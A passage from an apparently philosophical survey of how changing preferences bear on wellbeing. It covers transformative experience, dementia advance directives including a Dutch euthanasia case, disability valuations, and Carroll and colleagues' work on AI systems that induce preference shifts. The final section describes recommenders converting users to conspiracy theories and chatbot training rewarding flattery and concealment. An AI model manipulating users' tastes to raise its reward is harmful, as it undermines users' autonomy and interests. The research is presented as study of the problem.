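4. Some experiences are also *personally transformative*, meaning that they change what we care about. Even if we guessed correctly what the experience would be like, we might value it differently afterwards.

Paul thinks that having a first child is often transformative in both ways, so a prospective parent can't choose rationally by imagining life with a child and asking how much they would like it. Her argument doesn't apply to someone who decides on other grounds, such as a duty to continue the family or the effect on their finances. She suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

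The main reply is that we can know how good something is likely to be without knowing what it is like. If nine in ten people with your tastes enjoy durian, you have a good reason to expect to enjoy it, even if you can't imagine the taste. Pettigrew has seen some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with friends, without liking their friends any less. He could use their experience to estimate how likely his own preferences are to change in the same way, as his weighted average allows.

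The evidence on misprediction strengthens this reply. People predict their reactions to a state badly when they aren't in it, even one like hunger that they have experienced thousands of times. So knowing what an experience is like doesn't guarantee a good forecast, and imagining it may not be the best way to make one, even when we can. In a 2009 speed-dating study by Gilbert and colleagues, women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with a man predicted their own enjoyment more accurately than women who had read his profile and seen his photograph, though most women expected the profile to be the better guide.

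Other people's reports are harder to use for predicting what parenthood will be like than for predicting a speed date, which is short and familiar. The prospective parent has to decide which parents are enough like them. Most parents they could ask chose to have children, so their reports may be of little use to someone who is reluctant. And as Harman argues, parents' gladness that they had children is weak evidence that they chose well. We would learn more by asking both parents and similar people without children how satisfied they are with their lives than by asking parents whether they regret having children.

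Paul's own objection is that a choice based on other people's reports isn't authentic, which is a claim about how people should make decisions. Sarah Moss has suggested another defence of Paul, which Pettigrew also discusses. On this view, people should act only on what they know, and statistics about other parents may justify 70% confidence without giving anyone knowledge about their own case. This seems too strict as a general rule, because people reasonably take medicines based on statistics about other patients. Neither objection shows that the statistics are a poor guide to how the person's life would go.

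### What a wrong forecast means for each view

Even if only a person's present preferences count, wrong forecasts can matter, because many present preferences depend on forecasts. The hungry woman orders a snack because she wants to enjoy it later, so ordering one she won't enjoy is a mistake by her own present standard. Correcting a forecast won't change a preference that doesn't depend on it. Bykvist would still want to be honest if he learned that he would be happier as a liar than he had expected.

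Forecasts also affect how much respect we owe to past preferences. If the teenage Ellie wanted rock music at her fiftieth birthday only because she thought she would still like it, she was wrong about herself, and her friends can ignore her wish even if they think past desires count. This reason doesn't apply to the version of Ellie who demanded rock whatever her later tastes, since she knew she might change. It also doesn't apply to the author who gave up his wish for posthumous fame, unless he wanted fame only because he expected always to care about it.

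On the diagonal view, forecasts make no difference to how good a life is, but they do affect our evidence about it. If people predict their later attitudes badly, someone's choice of a life is weaker evidence that it suits them. It doesn't follow that someone else should choose for them, because an outsider may know how most people feel afterwards and still be wrong about this person.

Projection bias is more of a problem for views that combine a person's preferences, because its formula is also a weighted average of present and later tastes. Someone who wants to decide entirely by their later self's values but has an α of 0.4 will choose as if they had deliberately given their present self 40% of the weight. If they already intend to give their present self some weight, the bias increases that weight.

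In the adoption example, adopting won by 7.0 to 6.4 when the present self had a weight of 0.4. A person with an α of 0.5 would predict that their later self will rate both options at 6.5, halfway between their present ratings (4 and 7) and their later ones (9 and 6). Adopting then scores 5.5 and not adopting 6.7, the same scores as if the present self had a weight of 0.7. The person intends to give their later self a weight of 0.6 but in effect gives it 0.3. The error comes from the forecast rather than from Pettigrew's rule, so anyone following the rule should favour the later self more than their forecast suggests, or replace the forecast with evidence about other people.

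Economists who judge welfare by the choices people make when planning ahead have to decide which plans to use. In the Amsterdam experiment, people's plans for the same future hungry afternoon depended on whether they had just had lunch. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which people misunderstood their options, and those who had just eaten arguably misunderstood how hungry they would be. That leaves the people who planned while hungry, 78% of whom wanted the unhealthy snack. Correcting for projection bias therefore favors more chocolate here, whereas correcting for present bias favors more fruit.

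## Earlier and later judgments in dementia and disability

Advance directives about medical treatment take effect if a person loses the ability to make decisions. Most depend partly on a prediction about life in that condition, and the person may later seem to want something else. Doctors then have to choose between the earlier and later preferences. Health services face a related choice when they decide which treatments to pay for, because people who live with a condition often judge it less harshly than people who only imagine having it.

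### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember names, yet he had met few happier people. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which ordinary antibiotics would probably cure.

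Dworkin distinguishes between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in doing things because we enjoy them. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, gives the example of a casual golfer, who need not think that people who dislike golf are missing anything. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well by the person's own convictions, such as being close to one's children. A parent who stopped caring about this would, by their present lights, be making a mistake. Dworkin's argument runs roughly as follows:

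1. Margo's directive expressed a critical interest in how her life should end.
2. Critical interests generally matter more to a person's good than experiential ones.
3. Someone with severe dementia cannot take a view of their life as a whole, so Margo has no new critical interests to replace the old ones.
4. It is therefore better for her if doctors follow the directive, however much she enjoys her days.

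Dworkin also thinks that following Margo's advance directive respects her autonomy. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. Margo can no longer do this, so the decision she made when she was able to remains in force. *Life's Dominion* grants that withholding antibiotics may seem cruel, but *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* reports Dworkin's reply that ignoring her directive would be crueler.

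The argument assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. If they were not, one person would be refusing treatment on another's behalf. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin therefore treats the wishes of the competent person and the comfort of the person with dementia as competing interests of one person. He notes that many theories of personal identity would deny that they are the same person.

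Dworkin's third step is like the rule in Bykvist's attitude matrix that an entry stays blank if the person cannot grasp what it is about. Margo has attitudes towards her painting and her afternoons, and on the diagonal view these make her present years good. But she has no attitude towards her life as a whole. If we averaged her ratings of whole lives, as Bricker does, every rating would come from before her illness, and the average would favour letting her die. Bykvist's view of lifetime wellbeing also counts how much she likes the years she is living, so we would have to weigh her directive against her contentment.

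### Two replies to Dworkin

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes put a patient's present interests first and disregard a directive that would hasten the death of someone who can still enjoy and take part in life. People who write directives may know little about dementia, and Margo, unlike a competent patient, cannot revise her instructions as her illness develops. Dresser also doubts that most people think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end, since many take life as it comes. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities, including people with dementia.

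How much the point about ignorance matters depends on why Margo signed her directive. If she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong about her future, and her reason for refusing treatment no longer applies. But she might have known that she could be cheerful and found that prospect degrading. Then she made no mistake, and learning more about contented patients would not have changed her mind. A standard form rarely shows which of these views a person held, but adding the words "even if I seem happy" would make the second one clear.

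Margo also differs from people who give up a desire, such as Ellie, the former rock fan, because she never decided that her earlier view was wrong. In this respect she is like someone who dies still hoping that Venice will survive. But unlike the dead, Margo has many present interests that could conflict with her old wishes.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects Dworkin's third step, arguing that many people with dementia can still have critical interests. On her account, people who value something, rather than merely wanting it, think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and their self-respect depends partly on it. One of her examples is Dr B., an Alzheimer's patient who was proud to help with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He may have had no view of his life as a whole, but he valued the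 research and did not merely enjoy it.

If Jaworska is right, following a directive may override something a patient now values, not just something they enjoy. On her view, doctors need not do whatever a patient asks. A man with dementia might badly want a new truck but also value being able to leave money to his grandchildren. If the truck would use up that money, helping him live by his values would mean talking him out of it. Some patients eventually lose the capacity to value anything, and her argument does not protect them. Firlik's description does not settle whether Margo valued her painting or merely enjoyed it, so anyone who accepts Jaworska's view would need to know more about her before withholding the antibiotics.

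In English law, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. A refusal of life-saving treatment must state that it applies even if life is at risk. An advance refusal loses its force if the person does something clearly inconsistent with it, but the Act does not specify whether this includes things the person does after losing the capacity to decide.

### A Dutch prosecution

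Refusing antibiotics allows an illness to take its course, but Dutch law also lets people ask in advance for a doctor to end their lives. Since 2002, doctors who carry out euthanasia have been exempt from prosecution if they report it and meet certain requirements. The patient must have made a voluntary and well-considered request, and must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request made while the patient was competent can replace a spoken one.

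*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes the case of a woman who learned in October 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman signed a directive asking for euthanasia so that she would not have to live in one herself.

In 2015 she changed the directive. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, quotes both versions. In the first, she asked to receive euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In the second, she asked to receive it when she considered the time right, and "at my request". Late that year she often said at home that she wanted to die, "but not now".

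Early in 2016 her doctor judged that she could no longer decide about euthanasia, and she moved to a nursing home. There she cried, roamed the corridors day and night, hammered on doors until her hands hurt, and said up to twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the nursing-home doctor asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things were not that bad yet. Two independent doctors agreed that euthanasia would meet the legal requirements. In April the nursing-home doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She sat up during the lethal injection, and her family held her down while the doctor finished.

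Five bodies ruled on the case:

| Body | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Regional review committee | The directive was unclear, and the doctor should have stopped when the woman moved |
| Regional disciplinary board | The directive was ambiguous, and the doctor should have tried to discuss her plan with the woman: reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Agreed, but reduced the reprimand to a warning |
| District Court of The Hague, 2019 | The directive was clear enough in context: acquittal |
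| Supreme Court, 2020 | Upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary ruling |

The prosecutors said the doctor should have asked the woman whether she still wanted to die. The District Court replied that a patient who no longer understands death or euthanasia cannot confirm such a wish. Requiring her to do so would make the directive useless in the situation it was written for. The court was right that such a patient cannot confirm the wish, but what she says may still matter. The doctor had testified that she would have gone ahead even if the woman had said she did not want to die.

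The prosecutors did not appeal, but the Supreme Court's procurator general asked the court to clarify the law. In *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), the Dutch Supreme Court explains that a doctor may act on a written request from someone with advanced dementia if it specifically covers that situation. Doctors may interpret the request in light of the patient's other statements, but they may not act on it if the patient's words or behaviour show that their condition is not the one they had in mind. The patient must also be suffering unbearably.

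Buijsen thinks the judgment is badly flawed. The Act applies to patients who can no longer express their will. Read literally, this would cover only people in a deep coma. The court based its broader reading on old parliamentary papers and never mentioned human rights law, which requires states to protect vulnerable people from deaths they have not freely chosen. He accepts that the court's interpretation may be the best one, but says the court did not show this convincingly.

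### How the rules now treat a later "no"

After the ruling, the Dutch medical association dropped its advice against euthanasia for patients with whom doctors could not communicate, DutchNews.nl reported. The regional review committees (RTE) also rewrote their guidance. The current version, the RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), treats signs of reluctance differently depending on when they appear. If the patient could still decide about euthanasia at the time, the doctor can treat the signs as withdrawing or changing the directive. Later signs cannot withdraw the directive, but they can show that the patient is not in the state it describes or is not suffering unbearably. In either case the doctor must not proceed. Even if the patient is in the state they once dreaded, the doctor must also establish that they are suffering now.

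Asscher and van de Vathorst say that the law therefore requires earlier and current interests to agree. This rule resembles the intrapersonal Pareto criterion, which ranks one option above another only if none of a person's selves objects. When the criterion gives no ranking, the law still needs a default, and here the default is to keep the person alive. If Margo lived in the Netherlands, she could not have euthanasia while she was happy, whatever her directive said. Asscher and van de Vathorst think this is a mistake. They argue that a directive should morally prevail even if the patient shows no sign of suffering, because the patient weighed their interests while they could and can no longer do so.

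Doctors rarely use the rule. The RTE's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, records 499 notifications of euthanasia for dementia, and in 492 of them the patient could still decide. The committees reviewed eleven cases that year in which an earlier written request took the place of a spoken one.

A stricter rule also has a drawback, because people who fear that nobody will follow their directive may choose to die sooner. In Belgium, advance requests for euthanasia apply only to coma, according to De Standaard's *Aantal mensen dat voor euthanasie kiest stijgt nog door vergrijzing* (2026). People with dementia who want euthanasia must therefore have it while they are still competent. Belgium recorded 77 cases of euthanasia for dementia in 2025, up from 26 in 2021, according to Het Nieuwsblad's *Vorig jaar moesten 77 mensen net als Lode Deconinck te vroeg euthanasie* (2026). The figures do not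 show how many of these people would have waited under the Dutch rule.

### Disability from the inside and the outside

People with advanced dementia usually cannot compare their lives with the ones they had before, but people with physical disabilities can. The sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for a study published in 1999. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, though outsiders tended to assume that such lives were undesirable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the disability paradox.

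Health economists measure the same disagreement with the time trade-off method. Someone imagines living for ten years with a condition, then says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is eight, the condition has a value of 0.8, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, members of the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. A 1990 study by Norman Boyd and colleagues looked at colostomies, which are openings in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. People with a colostomy valued life with one at 0.92, while people without one valued it at 0.80.

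The gap does not always appear. A 2006 meta-analysis found no significant difference between patients' and the public's values, while a 2010 meta-analysis found that patients' values were somewhat higher overall, though not with every measurement method. Where there is a gap, the public may be mispredicting what the condition is like, patients may really have adapted to it, or patients may be using the scale differently.

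People who imagine a disability may mispredict life with it because they think only about what they would lose, or because they forget that their feelings would change. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson tested both explanations in 2005. Participants rated life with paraplegia more highly after thinking about how their feelings about past events had faded. Thinking about parts of life that paraplegia would not affect did not raise ratings. So people seem to know about adaptation but fail to apply what they know. This error goes beyond projection bias, since it also involves forgetting one's own experience of getting over things.

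**Adaptation.** Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people, and asked about their mood at random moments for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people had predicted a large difference. But the study compared two groups at one time, so it cannot show how the illness changed anyone's happiness. Richard Lucas (2007) instead used national surveys in Germany and Britain that interviewed the same people every year. Life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and hardly recovered. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), using British data, estimated that people recovered about 30% to 50% of what they had lost. So people do adapt, but often incompletely, and the extent probably varies with the condition.

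Suppose a woman rates her health at 70 out of 100 both before a stroke and two years after it. She may feel as well as she used to, or she may now compare herself with other stroke patients. Ubel and colleagues found evidence of this kind of shift in another 2005 study. Older people rated their health lower when the top of the scale was perfect health for a twenty-year-old than when it was perfect health for someone their own age. If only the woman's standard of comparison has changed, her second rating does not show that she has recovered.

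### Current patients, former patients and the public

Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) used colostomies to help separate these explanations. Some colostomies are temporary, so the researchers could compare people who had one, people whose surgeons had reversed theirs, and members of the public. Current and former patients reported similar levels of happiness. But former patients rated life with a colostomy about as low as the public did, and well below current patients' ratings. They would have given up more of their remaining years than current patients to live without one.

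The former patients had lived with a colostomy, so ignorance cannot explain their answers as it might explain the public's. A changed rating scale is also an unlikely explanation, because the question was about years of life. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had adapted, as the study's title, *Misremembering Colostomies?*, suggests. Or they may have remembered accurately but now care more about normal bodily function because they no longer have to accept losing it. The study compared different people, so the groups may also have differed in how bad their colostomies had been.

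Current patients would also have given up some of their remaining life to be rid of the colostomy, though they were about as happy as people whose colostomies had been reversed. A person's mood is therefore an incomplete guide to what they prefer. On a hedonist view, the colostomy did these patients little harm, but on a preference view the harm includes whatever made them willing to give up years of life to be without it.

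### Whose values set health budgets

Health services use these values to compare treatments. They multiply the years a treatment adds by the value of the patient's health in those years to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at a value of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. Health services can then compare the cost per QALY of different treatments.

NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, uses both patients' reports and the public's preferences. Under its 2022 methods manual, patients describe their health in a questionnaire, and the values attached to their answers come from the preferences of the general public. The values it had long used came from a 1993 survey of about 3,000 British adults. In the United States, an expert panel recommended using the general public's values in 1996, and its successor did so again in 2016. Sweden's pharmaceutical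 benefits agency instead preferred the values of people who had the condition in its 2003 guidelines.

The main argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers and people who pay for insurance fund the treatments, and any of them might fall ill. They can choose how to spend the money without knowing which illness they will have, whereas patients might exaggerate how bad their condition is to attract funding for it. The argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the condition is like. If the public undervalues life on dialysis because it forgets that people adapt, a health service that uses the public's values bases its decisions on a known mistake.

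But using patients' values can make a cure look hardly worth buying. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients who have adapted to it value it at 0.9. One treatment costs £100,000 and cures a patient who has 20 years to live. Another costs £450,000 and saves the life of a patient who will then live with the condition for 20 years.

| | Public value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
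| Cure | 8 QALYs at £12,500 each | 2 QALYs at £50,000 each |
| Life-saving treatment | 12 QALYs at £37,500 each | 18 QALYs at £25,000 each |

A health service that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would buy only the cure if it used the public's values, and only the life-saving treatment if it used the patients' values. So adaptation is good for patients but weakens their claim to a cure, while the public's low opinion of the condition weakens their claim to be kept alive. The second problem is one reason the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using research in a way that treats extending a disabled person's life as less valuable than extending another person's.

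If we used the patients' values for life-saving treatment and the public's for cures, saving a patient's life would be worth 18 QALYs and curing them straight afterwards another 8. The total of 26 is more than the 20 we would credit for saving someone who would have been healthy all along.

One could also ask how patients came to rate their lives highly. Paul Menzel and colleagues (2002) listed several ways in which people adapt, including learning new skills, taking up different activities, changing their goals, lowering their expectations and denying how ill they are. Someone who learns to get around a city in a wheelchair gives a higher rating because they have made their life better, while someone who no longer expects to leave the house may also give a higher rating, but more out of what resembles resignation. As with other adapted preferences, it is hard to tell these cases apart without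 a view about which goals are worth having.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) warns against using this possibility to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. If we already think a person's life must be bad, almost any contentment they express can look like adaptation. Her warning applies especially to conditions such as deafness, for which some people would refuse a cure. The current colostomy patients' answers avoid this difficulty, because they rated their lives highly but still said they would give up time to live without a colostomy.

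## What an AI system should aim at when it can change what its users want

Illness and injury change what patients want, and doctors then have to decide which of a patient's judgments to follow. An AI system that recommends videos or gives advice can itself change what its users want, which AI researchers call an induced preference shift. Its designers may then judge the system by how well it satisfies the new preferences.

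Suppose an app shows a user one item at a time. He rates item A at 3 and item B at 1, but seeing B once changes his ratings to 0 for A and 6 for B. The app can show four sequences over two steps, and we can score each by his ratings at the start, at each step or at the end.

| Items shown | Initial tastes | Tastes at each step | Final tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A, then B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
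| B, then A | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| B, then B | 2 | 7 | 12 |

An app trained to maximise his ratings as he gives them will show B twice. Compared with showing A twice, this loses 2 at the first step, because he would rather have seen A, and gains 3 at the second. Over ten steps, showing B scores 55 and showing A scores 30. This can happen without anyone intending manipulation, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, and here changing the user's tastes scores better than satisfying his current ones.

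Seeing A twice is better for him by his original tastes, 6 to 2, but seeing B twice is better by the tastes that B creates, 12 to 0. We get no verdict if we require both sets of tastes to agree, so we have to decide which tastes to use, as with advertising.

### A decision process with changing tastes

Researchers usually describe tasks like this as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

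*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how they evaluate a step, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same step can score differently depending on which θ we use. The paper calls this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the process is called normatively ambiguous. The app's choice between A and B is ambiguous in this sense.

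Carroll and colleagues argue that treating the user's tastes as part of the state of the world, with one reward function that depends on them, doesn't settle how to score outcomes when tastes change. This approach either commits us to scoring each step by the user's tastes at that step, which is only one possible answer, or leaves the question open. They also prove that once we choose a rule for scoring a whole sequence of events, we can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. So the new model's difficulty lies in choosing the rule.

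Because θ includes beliefs, a user the system has deceived counts as having a new reward function, just like one who has grown to love opera. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to separate these cases, perhaps by scoring each step as the user would if the user's beliefs were correct. But the methods developers use to learn a reward function from people's behaviour mix preferences with mistakes, cravings and passing moods.

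### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give such a system. The last column below applies them to the app, assuming the user would see A both times if the app left him alone.

| Objective | How it scores a sequence | What the app shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's tastes at each step | B, B |
| Final reward | By their tastes at the end | B, B |
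| Initial reward | By their tastes at the start | A, A |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes they would have had at each step without the system | A, A |
| Constrained real-time reward | By their tastes at each step, but the system may not alter how those tastes develop | A, A |
| Myopic reward | By their present tastes, looking only one step ahead | A, A |
| Privileged reward | By one set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
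| ParetoUD | By every set of tastes they could have, none of which may rank the result below inaction | A, A |

Most of these give the app the answer that seems safest, but Carroll and colleagues find examples where each one goes wrong or permits the app to do almost nothing.

**Real-time reward** resembles the diagonal view. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise long-term clicks implicitly use this objective. In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first he rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates seeing them at 100. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 (−100 + 100 + 100) and leaving him alone scores 30, so the system converts him.

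If Bob lowered his first rating below −100 to show how bad he thinks conversion is, his converted self could raise its rating in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues also prove that the result does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a person has two possible sets of tastes and the change from one to the other is permanent. If their average rating would be higher in the long run after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

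Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which real-time reward favours a change that the person would reject both before and after it. The person at first rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence raises these ratings to 25 and 20, so the person would still rather be left alone. Yet over three steps, leaving them alone scores 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping scores 45 (0 + 20 + 25). Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference the person holds both before and after the change, and they doubt that ratings given before the change can be compared with ratings given after it.

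Bykvist's diagonal view leads to the opposite verdict, because on that view a life can be better for someone even if they would prefer the alternative in both lives. But even if he is right about welfare, it doesn't follow that the system should change the person. Secretly drugging a friend would be wrong even if it made them happier. An AI system's objective has to reflect both how well the user's life goes and what the system is permitted to do to the user, and a theory of welfare covers only the first.

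**Final reward** rests on the appealing idea that people judge best in hindsight. But it gives no weight to anything the person thought earlier, so the system would convert Bob even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare it to a common way of training chatbots, in which people read finished answers and pick the better one. By the time they choose, the answers have already affected them, so training can reward flattery, false confidence and hiding information. The comparison assumes, among other simplifications, that every rater approaches each answer in the same frame of mind.

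**Initial reward** gives the system no credit for satisfying tastes it has created. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his tastes, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because someone whose tastes the system has preserved will report the same tastes again. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about whole populations, since an assistant that aims at its users' present preferences does not allow for changes in society.

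An AI assistant that maximizes initial reward can also change a person's tastes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Judged by his initial tastes, the assistant should still make him a poet and keep him writing, though he would by then rate every step at −10. The assistant would leave Derek alone if it maximized real-time reward instead, but it would then convert Bob, whom it leaves unconverted under initial reward.

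**Myopic reward** removes some bad incentives and creates others. A system that looks only one step ahead gains nothing from changing users' future tastes. But some harmful influence raises reward immediately. A misleading headline attracts more clicks today and makes the user trust later recommendations less. The system keeps choosing such headlines, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

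It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. Suppose a recommender always shows the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its designers keep retraining the predictor on the resulting sessions. Although the recommender chooses only one video at a time, Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle is equivalent to a standard method for finding the best long-run policy. If the predictions are accurate and the users don't change in other ways, the recommender ends up behaving as though it had planned the whole session.

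**Privileged reward** avoids these problems if the designer picks the right tastes. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an ambitious version, in which AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Like other appeals to idealised preferences, this does not settle which of Bob's selves, or Derek's, is the ideal one. Developers also cannot observe anyone in that ideal state.

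### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which limits the system to policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (UD). A policy is UD if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these policies, the system chooses one that it could not improve by one reward function's standard without making it worse by another's. This extends the intrapersonal Pareto criterion to selves who may never exist. It doesn't require us to compare the strength of different selves' preferences, because we compare each self's ratings only with that self's other ratings.

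This works in their example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is worst. An AI adviser may therefore encourage either career.

Such agreement is probably rare. In the examples of Bob and Derek, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that doing nothing always passes the test, so the criterion would often lead to inaction in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that their criterion is conservative, and suggest that if nothing else passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

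The verdict also depends entirely on what counts as doing nothing, because the criterion settles the conflict between the app user's old and new tastes in favour of whatever would have happened anyway. His old tastes favour A and his new ones favour B, so he ranks the sequences in opposite orders before and after the change. If he would otherwise have seen A twice, only the sequence A, A passes, and likewise for B.

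Another problem with ParetoUD is that it lets every possible self object. Suppose a tutoring program could teach a pupil algebra, which she wants to learn and would be glad to have learned. If the program could also turn her into someone who despises learning, that possible self would rate the lessons below doing nothing, so the lessons would fail the test even if the program never changed her in that way. Bricker objected to letting reckless possible selves help judge a life, and ParetoUD lets any one of them rule out an action.

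### Two stories with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula could solve the problem using only the ratings. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100, even those she receives when tired, and being left alone at −100.

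Diana's ratings and probabilities are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her tastes just as they change his. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her and would not want the recommender to convert him. Any rule that uses only the ratings and probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so by those people's judgment it gets at least one wrong. Someone who thinks the trainer should also leave Diana alone can accept such a rule, but would then have to oppose a lot of ordinary encouragement.

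Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works only because the model leaves things out. A fuller description could specify that Bob's new tastes rest on false beliefs, or that Diana had asked for a trainer who would push her. But they doubt that designers can record every such fact for a system that deals with politics, hobbies, travel and health all at once. The argument still suggests looking at how a change comes about, since the two stories differ in this respect and the ratings record only what people want before and after.

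### Comparing users with how they would have changed anyway

One approach is to allow changes that would have happened without the system and penalise the rest. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for systems that choose what people see online. It proposes training a model on records of what users saw and chose, then using it to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes before the recommender is deployed.

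To judge the predicted changes, they define "safe shifts", which they trust not to be harmful. One standard is that the user's tastes stay as they were. Another is that tastes develop naturally, ideally meaning as they would if the user could see everything available and choose freely. Because no such user exists, they use someone who sees a random selection instead. The training objective then adds up how much users like what they choose, judged by their current tastes, their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

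They tested this on simulated users, whose behaviour they adapted from the theory of chosen preferences, in which people adopt the outlook they expect will satisfy them. Users with some tastes made more predictable choices, so they were easier to satisfy. These are the average total scores over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
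|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty drove users towards one narrow range of tastes. They liked what it showed them, but its recommendations had slightly negative value by their initial tastes. With the penalty, it did far better by the other two standards and about 30% worse by current tastes. The improvement is unsurprising, since Carroll and colleagues trained the system on those standards, but the 30% loss gives some idea of how much a company might lose by using the penalty. The penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on a model learned from past choices instead of on the simulated users. The results don't show how large the problem is in practice, because the researchers deliberately built a simulation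 in which the recommender could gain by changing users' tastes.

Choosing the baseline is the harder problem, because random recommendations change people too. In the app example, a random feed would show B at the first step half the time. At the second step, the user's average rating would then be 1.5 for A (half of 3) and 3.5 for B (half of 1 plus half of 6). If we judged the app by these ratings alone, its best sequence would be A then B, which scores 6.5, even though a user who has seen only A rates B at 1. Adding the scores from all three standards gives a more sensible result here, because showing A twice then scores 16.5, more than any other sequence. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about how to value a change.

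For many systems, it is unclear what would count as their absence. If everyone a person knows uses the same feed, that person's tastes would reflect the feed even if they never opened it. In the headline example in their later paper, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site that ranked posts by votes would show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. A chatbot that refuses to answer a question about religion may influence the person asking as much as one that answers.

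A baseline can be clear and still be bad. If someone's gambling habit would have grown worse without the system, nobody should want to protect that "natural" development. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing people with how they would have changed without intervention helps to limit manipulation, but say it is not enough when existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A ban on altering how tastes develop would also prevent a therapy chatbot from doing its job. The natural shifts objective does not always prevent harm either, because Derek would go on wanting to be a poet without his assistant, so by that standard the assistant should make him one.

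### Consent and later endorsement

Bob and Diana's ratings do not show whether either of them wanted to change. One person who rates opera at 1 may wish they loved it, while another may dread becoming an opera lover. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot record this difference directly, because people in it rate what happens at each step, not changes in their tastes. Adding ratings of those changes would let a system ask for consent before it changed anyone.

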